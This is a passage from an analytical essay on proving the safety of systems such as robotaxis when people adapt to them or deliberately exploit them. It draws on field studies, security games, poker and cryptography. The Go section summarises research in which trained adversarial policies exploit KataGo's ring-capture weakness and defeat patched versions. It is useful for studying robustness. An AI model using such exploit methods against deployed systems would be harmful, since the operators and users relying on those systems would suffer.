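Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* quotes a Washington Post columnist who tried to cross in front of driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, more than 20 times. The taxis stopped about three times in ten, though with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. He could make a car stop by darting into the street. If that is typical, the cars give pedestrians a reason to dart out, because waiting at the kerb often doesn't work.

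Studies of larger groups disagree about whether pedestrians are more or less cautious around automated cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an online survey in which 493 Australians said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. But *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) describes field experiments in which pedestrians were more cautious near automated cars and often waited until the car slowed down. Both could be true if people are wary of an unfamiliar machine now but expect to trust it later. The second paper also notes that few studies compare the two kinds of car when a collision is imminent, which is the case that matters most for a safety proof. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026)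 uses recordings of real crossings in front of automated cars, but it analyses how people adjust their speed once they are in the road, so it can't show whether more of them step out.

### What drivers say they would do

Dalrymple and colleagues use aggressive drivers as an example of how test results can go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once per million miles, but that may stop being true if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. They cite a 2020 survey by Peng Liu, a human-factors researcher at Zhejiang University, and his colleagues in support.

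*Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) describes the survey, which measured stated intentions. The researchers gave 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea eleven traffic scenarios, such as being stuck behind a slow car in the middle lane. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to do something aggressive, such as overtaking on the right. Each participant saw either a version with an automated car or one with a human driver. Overall, people were more willing to act aggressively towards the automated car. The researchers asked each person only once, so the survey can't show that aggression grows with familiarity. Dalrymple and colleagues' claim is conditional, and the survey supports it only as a possibility.

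Later surveys by Liu's group gave mixed results. In one, 622 people reported more anger at automated cars than at human drivers for the same annoying behaviour. In another, people said they would be equally polite to both. *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles* (Wang, Xiao and Liang, 2026) also studies intentions, at junctions without traffic lights.

### What drivers do

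Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, observed eighteen men driving their own cars along a quiet road in the Netherlands, where they met a Toyota Prius. In some runs the Prius carried a fake laser scanner and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver kept his hands low on the wheel. The same professional driver drove it at the same speeds in every run, so any difference in the men's behaviour came from what they believed about the car.

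In one experiment, men watched a Prius approach at 40 km/h and signalled by hand the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of it. They accepted significantly shorter gaps when the car looked automated. Nine of them then read that the car drove very safely, and their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 s. Eight others read that the car sometimes misjudged its surroundings, and their gaps barely changed. The groups were very small, and their averages already differed by 2.1 s before the men read anything. The men also never actually pulled out.

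When the men actually overtook the Prius, they moved back in 1.3 s ahead of it on average after reading the favourable paragraph, compared with 1.7 s in runs before they had read anything. Among those who followed the Prius before overtaking, the distance they left when moving back in also shrank from one encounter to the next, but their following distance did not change significantly. Soni and colleagues suggest that drivers were less cautious only where they expected the car behind to maintain the gap.

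Other findings on following distance conflict. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites recordings of real traffic in which people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Soni and colleagues summarise a Chinese field test of ten drivers, in which those who believed in the technology followed more closely and sceptics stayed further back. The average distance can therefore hardly change even when individual drivers change their behaviour, so a proof has to cover both groups.

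The largest comparison in real traffic comes from Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They searched 25,906 recordings of 9.1 s each from Waymo's cars for drivers who changed lanes into the space just ahead of another vehicle.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
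| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the driver cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The difference in median gap remained among cut-ins at similar speeds, but it was modest. If we pick one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo has the shorter gap about 57 per cent of the time.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting the Waymo's caution, or may have learned that it brakes reliably. As evidence of exploitation, they point out that drivers cutting in on a Waymo had a larger speed advantage over it. But a car that cuts in at a higher speed is pulling away from the car behind it. In 91.4 per cent of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo, the gap wasn't closing at that moment, so many of these short gaps were probably harmless.

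For a safety proof, the last two rows on gaps matter more than the median. If a model assumes that nobody cuts in closer than 10 m, drivers leave the behavioural envelope more often around a Waymo than around a human driver, but with a limit of 5 m they leave it less often. Slow traffic may explain part of this, because drivers squeeze into tiny gaps at low speed and the cut-ins in front of human drivers were slower. Either way, the change in typical behaviour is a bad guide to the change in rare behaviour. Very short gaps were rarer around a Waymo in the recordings, whereas if gaps followed a bell curve, the shift that Alhuraish and colleagues measured (0.22 standard deviations) would make a gap four standard deviations below the average about two and a half times as common.

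The data are also older than the paper, as Waymo released the dataset in 2021, before most of its driverless service existed. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared it with independent recordings from Phoenix and warned that models based only on the Waymo data may understate how varied and risky real driving is. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi passengers in China in late 2025. Passengers complained that the cars drove too cautiously. Other drivers could exploit that caution, but interviews with passengers can't measure whether they do.

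### Blocking and vandalising driverless cars

Some people obstruct driverless cars on purpose. Wang (2025) reported in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* that a crowd in San Francisco blocked a Waymo in September 2025 and men climbed on top of it. At one point three of the cars were stuck. Researchers had seen milder obstruction years earlier, when they drove cars with hidden drivers on public roads to see how people would react. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) calls this behaviour "griefing", a word for harassment in online games.

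In 404 Media's *Men Harassed a Woman in a Driverless Waymo*, a passenger describes how a man stood in front of her car at a red light while another made gestures at her. The car did not move and was still stalled after the men left. The worst-case proofs described earlier treat a stationary car as safe because their specification is about collisions, but stopping left this passenger exposed to harassment. A specification for a driverless taxi would have to cover people who use its cautious driving to trap someone inside.

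We can't tell from these reports how often such things happen, because they don't give the number of trips. Crash counts don't show this either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, but inattention could explain those crashes as easily as hostility.

### Older evidence from anti-lock brakes

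Long before self-driving cars, researchers asked whether people offset the benefit of safer equipment by taking more risks, an effect called *risk compensation*. In the best-known trial, a Munich taxi company in the 1980s ran some of its cars with anti-lock brakes and others without. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully and had about as many accidents as the others. Reviews of other safety measures have since found that people usually offset part of the benefit or none of it.

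Suppose better brakes would prevent 40 of every 100 crashes if nobody changed how they drove. If drivers offset a quarter of that benefit by taking more risks, the brakes prevent 30. If they offset all of it, as the Munich drivers seem to have done, the brakes prevent none. A proof that assumes the brakes prevent all 40 is wrong in both cases. The Munich result can't be applied directly to automated cars, because a taxi driver feels his own brakes every day, whereas a pedestrian reacts to someone else's car and may meet an automated one only once a month. The trial's design is still worth copying, because it compared similar drivers in the same city, measured their behaviour and followed them for years.

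### When an operator changes how its cars drive

Companies have tried to make their cars harder to exploit. In 2016 Volvo announced that it planned to leave its first automated cars unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't single them out. A Waymo director said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company was making its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A pedestrian noticed the difference when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it.

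In the crosswalk game, an assertive car deters people from stepping out only if they think it might not stop. If it always stops, they may eventually find out and start stepping out again. So the behaviour that engineers measure in the first weeks after an update makes the car more assertive may not last.

The update was also a chance to measure how much people react to a change of policy, which the retraining and widened safety margins in the previous section depend on. None of the studies of automated cars above measured this. Soni and colleagues changed only what drivers believed, and Alhuraish and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in a single period. Their results suggest that behaviour can shift by 10 to 20 per cent and that a paragraph of text can cause some of that shift, but they can't show where behaviour settles. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated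 cars keep an extra 2 m of room when someone might cut in. If Waymo did so, drivers might react differently to its cars, and researchers would have to measure the gaps again.

A proper test would count how often people step out or cut in front of the cars before and after a software update, and compare the change with the change in a city where the cars kept the old software. If 5 per cent of pedestrians step out beforehand, detecting a rise to 6 per cent takes about 8,000 encounters in each period. If only one person in 10,000 does something, detecting a rise of a fifth takes over four million encounters in each period. A large operator could collect that many, since Deng and He report that the Chinese service Apollo Go had completed 17 million rides by November 2025. An outside verifier would need the company's recordings and the dates of its software updates.

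## Opponents who study the system

A pedestrian who steps in front of a car usually means no harm, but a burglar, a poacher or a hacker wants the system to fail and can search for behaviour that its designers didn't expect. The inequality P(harm) ≤ ε + δ still holds against such people. However, designers can no longer estimate δ, the probability of leaving the behavioural envelope, from past encounters, because an attacker who finds a way out of the envelope can use it every time.

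### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets and can stand at only one of them. The attacker picks one target and succeeds if the guard isn't there, causing a loss of 4 at the first target or 1 at the second. If the guard stands at the first with probability *p*, the average loss is 4(1 − *p*) when the attacker picks the first target and *p* when he picks the second. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 0.8. This worst-case policy loses 0.8 on average whichever target the attacker picks. Knowing *p* doesn't help him, as long as he can't see where the guard is standing that day.

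Suppose records show that 90 per cent of attacks hit the first target. A guard who always stands there has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Once an attacker notices that nobody guards the second target, he hits it every time and the loss rises to 1.

| Share of time at the first target | Loss if attackers behave as in the records | Loss if the attacker knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
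| 90% | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1 |

Someone who cares about average losses might reasonably gamble on always guarding the first target, because this reduces the loss by 0.7 while the records hold and increases it by 0.2 when they don't. But a verifier who certified a loss of 0.1 would be wrong by a factor of ten.

The gamble can also be much worse. If the records showed 90 per cent of attacks on the *second* target, the best reply would be to stand there, for an average loss of 0.4. An attacker who noticed would then take the first target every time, and the loss would be 4, five times the loss under the worst-case policy.

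The calculation has the same form as the Hamilton-Jacobi games described earlier, but the adversary is now a real opponent rather than a modelling device used to account for every possible pedestrian.

### People as attackers

Security agencies have used this kind of reasoning to schedule real patrols. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. In the security version, the defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker studies them and picks the target that is best for him. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) credits ARMOR, a scheduling system at Los Angeles International Airport, with helping to make this the standard model of defenders and attackers.

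Some attackers do no surveillance, and a defender can't always tell whether she faces one of them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that in games like the airport's she doesn't need to know, because the best strategy against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't.

A more serious difficulty is that real attackers make mistakes. The two sides usually value targets differently, so the standard solution exploits the attacker's preferences. It may leave one target only slightly less attractive to him than another, even though losing the first would be a disaster for the defender. A perfectly rational attacker never chooses the first target, but a person may miss the difference and attack it.

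Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to model the mistakes with *quantal response*, which is the noisily rational formula from the section on probabilities, with a parameter *λ* in place of *β*. The other is to limit the damage from any mistake without predicting it. MATCH, a method that Pita, John and colleagues presented in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* in 2012, picks the defender's best strategy subject to this rule:

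defender's extra loss when the attacker deviates ≤ *c* × what the attacker himself gives up by deviating

If *c* is zero, no deviation may increase the defender's loss, and the rule gives the same protection as the worst-case policy. If *c* is very large, the rule has almost no effect, and the defender again relies on the attacker being rational. Pita and colleagues set *c* to 1 throughout.

They tested both remedies on 363 people recruited online, who played 8,823 games. In each game, the player attacked one of eight gates protected by three guards, after seeing the rewards, penalties and probability of a guard at each gate. In 100 new settings, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42 and significantly worse in 6. The quantal-response predictions failed a statistical test of fit in 83 of the 100. They then re-estimated *λ* for 15 of the settings where MATCH had won, and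 got values from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH still won 8 of these and lost none. Since they chose the 15 from MATCH's wins, this comparison favours MATCH, but the spread in *λ* also suggests that an estimate of how rational attackers are in one setting is a poor guide to the next.

A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replied with a better model of the attacker. People may not multiply rewards by probabilities at all, so the new model simply adds up three numbers, each with its own weight:

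attractiveness = −9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

(Penalties are negative.) With these weights, raising guarding by ten percentage points deterred people about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The model's predictions fitted people's choices in only 51 per cent of the test settings, but that was good enough for planning. A defender who used the model beat MATCH significantly in 13 of 22 settings and lost in 1. Each setting had at least 45 people recruited online.

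The advantage shrank when the attackers or the game changed. Against 27 serving or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, the model did better in 6 settings and worse in 3. In a larger game with 24 targets, it did better in 8 and worse in 3, which improved to 11 and 1 after the researchers refitted the weights to that game. It also beat a version of MATCH that used the model's formula and a tuned *c* by only 5 settings to 3. Limiting the damage is therefore nearly as good as using a behavioural model, unless the model's data come from the same people playing the same game.

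These attackers had little chance to learn. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers over five rounds spread across weeks. Players placed snares in a park of 25 cells while nine rangers patrolled according to probabilities shown on the map. After each round the defender refitted its model and changed the patrols. The poachers also adapted, depending on whether their last attempt had succeeded, and existing models did not account for this.

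Early data were also misleading because the patrols in the first round showed poachers only a narrow range of situations, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Nguyen and colleagues' formula, fitted to these early games, gave guards a *positive* weight, as if patrols attracted poachers, although the players mostly chose lightly guarded cells. Kar and colleagues prove that a defender who believes this should stop randomising. The modelling error would therefore have produced fixed patrols, which are the easiest to evade. Kar and colleagues' own model allows for adaptation and for the way people misjudge probabilities, and they report that it did better in every round.

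PROTECT, a deployed patrol-scheduling system, uses quantal response, but according to *Beyond Best Response*, models of deception in cyber-physical security still assume a perfectly rational attacker.

### Exploiting an opponent in poker

A defender can strike a balance between trusting the records completely and ignoring them. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) shows how to do this in two-player limit Texas Hold'em. It measures a strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much a perfect opponent could win from it beyond what the rules of the game already give him. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. In the guard game, where a perfect attacker gets 0.8 against the worst-case policy, always guarding the first target has an exploitability of 0.2.

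A *restricted Nash response* is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability *w* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. It is the best reply to the model among all strategies that are no more exploitable than itself.

In the guard game, the guard should stay at the first target whenever more than a fifth of attacks will hit it, because at one fifth the expected losses at the two targets are equal (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8). An opponent who follows the records with probability *w* hits the first target at least 0.9*w* of the time. So the guard should always stand there if *w* is above about 22 per cent, and play 80/20 if it is below. The switch is abrupt because the game is so small. Poker has enough options for the best policy to change gradually, and the first steps away from the best reply lose little profit. Johanson and colleagues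 found that giving up a little profit against the modelled opponent often greatly reduced exploitability.

They played the strategies against a set of poker programs. The table shows the winnings, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, of the strategies aimed at a weak program called A80. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A80 | Worst result against any program | Average |
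|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to A80 | +1,048 | −557 | −148 |
| Restricted Nash response to A80 | +293 | −29 | +46 |
| Near-equilibrium | +41 | 0 | +56 |

The best reply won heavily against A80 but lost to every other program. Its worst loss was to A60, a program weak enough that the near-equilibrium strategy beat it easily. The restricted strategy won seven times as much from A80 as the near-equilibrium strategy did and lost very little against the others, though its average was slightly lower.

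The researchers chose *w* so that exploitability would be about 100. They calculated this in a simplified version of the game with about 6 billion states, because the full game has nearly 10¹⁸. They warn that exploitability in the full game may differ. The figure limits losses only in the simplified game, so a verifier couldn't certify it for the full game.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

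KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program could feed positions to KataGo's neural network and see its output, but had no access to its weights. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

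The first attacker worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new attacker. It took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

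The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger one move before the capture. Letting KataGo search longer helped only a little. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

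The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. An expert player on the team learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and to the researchers' knowledge nobody had exploited the weakness. They couldn't calculate KataGo's exploitability, because Go has about 10¹⁷² states. Training an attacker gives only a lower bound on how badly a program can lose. If that attacker fails, the program may still lose to a different one.

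#### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, started from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again, taking 47 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they used a different type of neural network, in case the old design couldn't recognise large rings properly.

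| Defence | Against the original attacker | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | Never loses | Loses 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Robust | Loses 42% |
| Different type of network | Loses 2.5% | Loses 78% |

The last column is for 65,536 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, with less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing budget, won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. In the nine-round scheme, though, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so the defender will have learned from every attack found while many of its weaknesses remain.

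Most of the successful new attacks still used rings. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer confirms that two of the variants that might look different also use them. Human beginners can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, but KataGo learned to avoid particular rings and then fell for slightly different ones.

The 56 per cent figure is for KataGo's network of May 2024. Newer networks may well resist the attackers of that time, but earlier networks also resisted the attackers they had trained against, until somebody trained new ones. Tseng and colleagues think full robustness may be possible with training against many more kinds of attack, or with other training methods.

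Go should be an easy case, since the rules are fixed, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and KataGo trained entirely on games against an opponent trying to win. Suppose KataGo had won three million games in a row against professionals. By the 3/*n* rule, its chance of losing to a professional would be below one in a million. That bound would hold for professionals, but an attacker who loses to amateurs would still beat KataGo. Strong play against the opponents a designer expects doesn't limit how often a system loses to others.

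### Partly shared interests and several players

The worst-case policy is especially useful in a two-player game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such a game every equilibrium has the same value, and a strategy from one equilibrium works just as well against a strategy from another, so the guard doesn't have to guess the attacker's strategy. Both properties can fail when the players share some interests.

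Suppose two cars meet on a wide, unmarked road and each must keep to its left or its right. They pass safely if both choose the same rule and crash otherwise. A car that always keeps right will always crash if the other keeps left. Flipping a coin minimizes the worst-case crash probability, which is then one half whatever the other car does. In a country where everyone keeps right, the coin-flipping car would crash in half its encounters, while a car that trusted the custom would never crash. The bound is correct, but a policy designed for an enemy endangers drivers who also want to pass safely.

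With several players, the best policy depends on who is working together. The guard's 80/20 policy loses 0.8 to one attacker, but two attackers who agree to hit both targets cause a loss of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The policy that minimises the worst-case loss against such a pair is to stand at the first target all the time and lose 1, but a single observant attacker could exploit that policy. Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries* that earlier models of security games left out collusion.

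Equilibrium strategies also lose their protection when opponents cooperate, because an equilibrium rules out gains only for a player who changes strategy alone. In three-player poker, two players who cooperate secretly can take money from a third who plays his equilibrium strategy perfectly. He could limit his losses by treating everyone else as one hostile team, but with many players that limit is often too weak to be useful. A car that treated all other traffic this way would have to stay in the parking lot, as in the example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

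### Guarantees that need no model of conduct

Some guarantees hold whatever the opponent wants and however cleverly they play, because the designer chose the rules of the interaction. The best-known examples come from cryptography, data privacy and auctions.

#### Cryptography

A typical cryptographic proof shows that anyone who could break a code quickly could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring an enormous number, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof covers every possible attack strategy, rational or not, and the only limit it puts on the attacker is computing power. For example, an attacker who tries a trillion keys a second for a century has about a one in a hundred thousand trillion chance of finding a secret key of 128 binary digits.

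One remaining assumption is that the underlying problems are hard. Nobody has proved this, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. Another is that the key stays secret. An attacker may be able to infer it from how long a chip takes to do its calculations, or can phone an employee and ask for it, so the model must again include human behaviour.

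#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published statistics. Let *M* be a procedure that adds random noise to its answers. It is *η*-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^*η* × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*)

(Textbooks usually write ε for *η*.) A small *η* means that the output looks almost the same whether or not her record is included.

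A survey about drug use can limit what each answer reveals by using coin flips. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A user says "yes" with probability 0.75 and a non-user with probability 0.25, so the ratio between the probabilities of any answer is never more than 3, and *η* is ln 3, or about 1.1. The researchers can still estimate how common drug use is, because the share of "yes" answers is 0.25 plus half the true share. If an employer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a respondent used drugs, seeing her "yes" raises it to 25 per cent. Her answer can at most triple the odds, whatever he knew before and however much computing power he has.

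The guarantee weakens each time she answers. If she answers the same question five times with fresh coins, the odds can grow by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the employer's 10 per cent can become 96. Somebody therefore has to count all the answers published about her. The coins must be properly random, and where an organisation adds the noise centrally, people have to trust it with the true data. The definition also protects only what her own record adds, so her brother can still reveal a good deal about her genome by publishing his.

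#### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 80, any bid above 80 wins at a price of 80, so bidding 70 would miss a gain of 20. If the best rival bid is 120, she could win only by bidding more than 120, and would then lose 20. Bidding 100 is never worse than any other bid, so she needs no model of her rivals.

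The argument assumes that she knows what the item is worth to her and that the seller is honest. A seller who sees her bid can invent a rival bid of 99. The rivals can also cheat the seller by agreeing that one will stay out so that another pays less.

The guarantee is about which bid is best, but people don't always make that bid. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987 that participants in laboratory second-price auctions tended to bid more than the item was worth to them, and later experiments have found the same. Suppose the item is worth 100 to one person, who bids 100, and 90 to another, who bids 105. The second person wins, pays 100 and loses 10. The auction has failed to give the item to the person who values it most, although nobody cheated.

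Misreporting also happens when the stakes are high. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied the system that assigns Israeli graduates to master's courses in psychology. Applicants do best by ranking courses honestly, but some ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, which can't have been their real preference.

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers an explanation for why people often fail to bid honestly in a second-price sealed auction, even though honesty is their best strategy. To see that it is best, a bidder has to reason through each possible rival bid. In a clock auction, where the price rises and bidders drop out, she only has to stay in while the price is below her value. The two formats give the same result when everyone plays well, but Li's participants made the best choice much more often in the clock auction. A designer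 whose proof assumes honest bids can therefore make that assumption more reliable by using a clock auction, though she would still have to measure how many people bid honestly.

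## Limits on predicting agents that reason about the predictor

A bidder in a second-price auction doesn't need to model her rivals, but some designers do need a model of an opponent. If that opponent is also modelling the system, each model has to contain the other, which raises the question of whether such models are possible even in principle.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, in a book on economic forecasting, with a story from Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover that stops only at Canterbury. If Holmes plans to go to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and go to Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train. Thinking harder doesn't help, because any conclusion one man reaches gives the other a reason to change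 his own.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the puzzle in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by letting both men choose at random. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escaped through Dover to the Continent, and 0 if Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty went on to Dover. Holmes should get off at Canterbury with 60 per cent probability. Moriarty then averages 40 points whichever station he chooses, so knowing Holmes's probabilities doesn't help him, and the regress stops.

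Holmes has to know Moriarty's payoffs to work out the odds. If Moriarty lost 100 points from an escape instead of 50, Holmes should get off at Canterbury two times in three. Real opponents rarely disclose their payoffs, so a player would have to learn how they behave by watching them.

### Rational players who never learn

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, prove that this kind of learning can fail completely. Their example is matching pennies, in which A and B each choose heads or tails every day. A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. The prizes are snacks and drinks whose exact value to each player is private. Suppose losing is worth −1 to B and winning is worth 1, except that when A plays heads and she plays tails, she wins a drink she particularly likes, worth 1.04 to her.

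Suppose B thinks A will play heads with 50 per cent probability. Heads is then worth 0 to her on average and tails 0.02, so if she is perfectly rational, she plays tails for certain. If A is a good forecaster, he expects that and plays tails too, which makes her forecast wrong by 50 percentage points. Both forecasts can be right only if the players randomise. B will randomise only if she is indifferent between heads and tails, which happens when she puts the probability that A plays heads at exactly 50/101.

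Her beliefs almost never produce exactly the forecast that would make her indifferent. Each day has four possible outcomes, so after ten days there are about a million possible histories, and her beliefs turn each history into one forecast. The forecast that would make her indifferent depends on her private tastes, which could put it anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that it equals any of those million forecasts is zero. The same is true after any number of days.

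This argument covers only players who ignore the future. The full theorem allows them to care about it, as long as later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. It assumes that nature draws each player's payoffs once, at random, from a small continuous range around 1 and −1. Both players know the range, but they see only their own payoffs and learn about each other only from past moves. Foster and Young then argue by contradiction:

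1. Suppose both players eventually forecast well. Each can secure an average payoff of about zero by flipping a fair coin every day. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so neither can expect much more than zero.
2. If A were nearly certain to play heads on some day, B would foresee it, win almost a full point by playing tails, and flip coins from then on. That is more than she can expect, so A must be randomising. The same reasoning applies to B, and to as many days in a row as we like.
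3. A player who randomises on all those days must be indifferent between playing heads throughout and playing tails throughout. Over a long enough run, only an exact coincidence in his payoffs makes the two equal, and the probability of that is zero.

So with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. Play doesn't settle near an equilibrium either.

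The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. In the example, B loses only 0.01 points a day by flipping a fair coin instead of playing tails. If both players ignored such small losses and flipped coins, they could both forecast 50 per cent and be right. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are almost rational in this way, and who test their hypotheses about each other and replace the ones that fail. The theorem also doesn't apply if a player can read the other's payoffs or source code. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer who only counts heads may see steady long-run frequencies even though the players can't forecast each other.

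### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved an earlier and more optimistic theorem in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Their players begin with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs give positive probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies, which economists call a *grain of truth*, the players learn to predict one another and play approaches an equilibrium.

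The theorem holds because the probability B initially gives to A's true strategy limits how often she can predict him badly. Suppose that probability is one in a thousand, and the strategy never randomises. The probability her beliefs give to his whole sequence of moves can then never fall below one in a thousand. Each time she gives only 50 per cent to a move he was certain to make, that probability halves, so she can make at most nine errors of this size. This limit is of less use in a safety proof, because the theorem doesn't specify when the errors will come, and any of them could cause an accident.

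*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each believes that the other cooperates until some fixed round, which may never come, or until somebody defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any such beliefs is itself a strategy of this form, so each player's beliefs include the other's actual strategy. This condition is called a grain of truth. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if we add "copy the opponent's last move" to the strategies that each player thinks possible, the best reply may no longer be among them, and then the grain of truth is lost.

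### Nachbar's objection

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many repeated games, if players start with suitably diverse beliefs and then choose their best strategies, each chooses one that the other was certain would not be played.

In matching pennies, for example, suppose each player believes the other is tossing a coin with an unknown but fixed bias, and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After ten days on which A played heads six times, B estimates his bias at 7/12, or about 58 per cent, so her best reply is to play tails for certain. A does the same kind of calculation about her. Both are following definite rules that respond to the evidence, although each is convinced that the other is tossing a coin.

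Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, shows that in a large class of games, players' beliefs can't let them learn to predict every opponent's strategy those beliefs include, give each player a best reply among the strategies the other thinks possible, and also be diverse enough not to assume the outcome in advance. The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin", an opponent's strategy against which it is a mistake. If A always plays heads, his evil twin is a B who always plays tails. Diverse beliefs include this B, and once A learned to predict her he would have to abandon his strategy, so it can't have been a best reply throughout. The conflict persists even when players randomise and accept strategies that are only nearly optimal. The coin-flipping players above avoid it only because their beliefs already contain the equilibrium.

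Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks for too much. In many games the evil twin also hurts herself, which a rational opponent would never do. In the previous section's example, where two cars on an unmarked road must each keep left or right, the evil twin of a driver who always keeps right always keeps left and crashes every time. Norman requires players to learn only the play that optimising players would produce, which makes learning possible in many games where the players want to coordinate. Problems remain for impatient players in games like matching pennies, where the best move is the one the opponent doesn't expect.

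This helps with ordinary traffic, since most road users want to avoid a crash, but it doesn't help a verifier whose model has to include a thief.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

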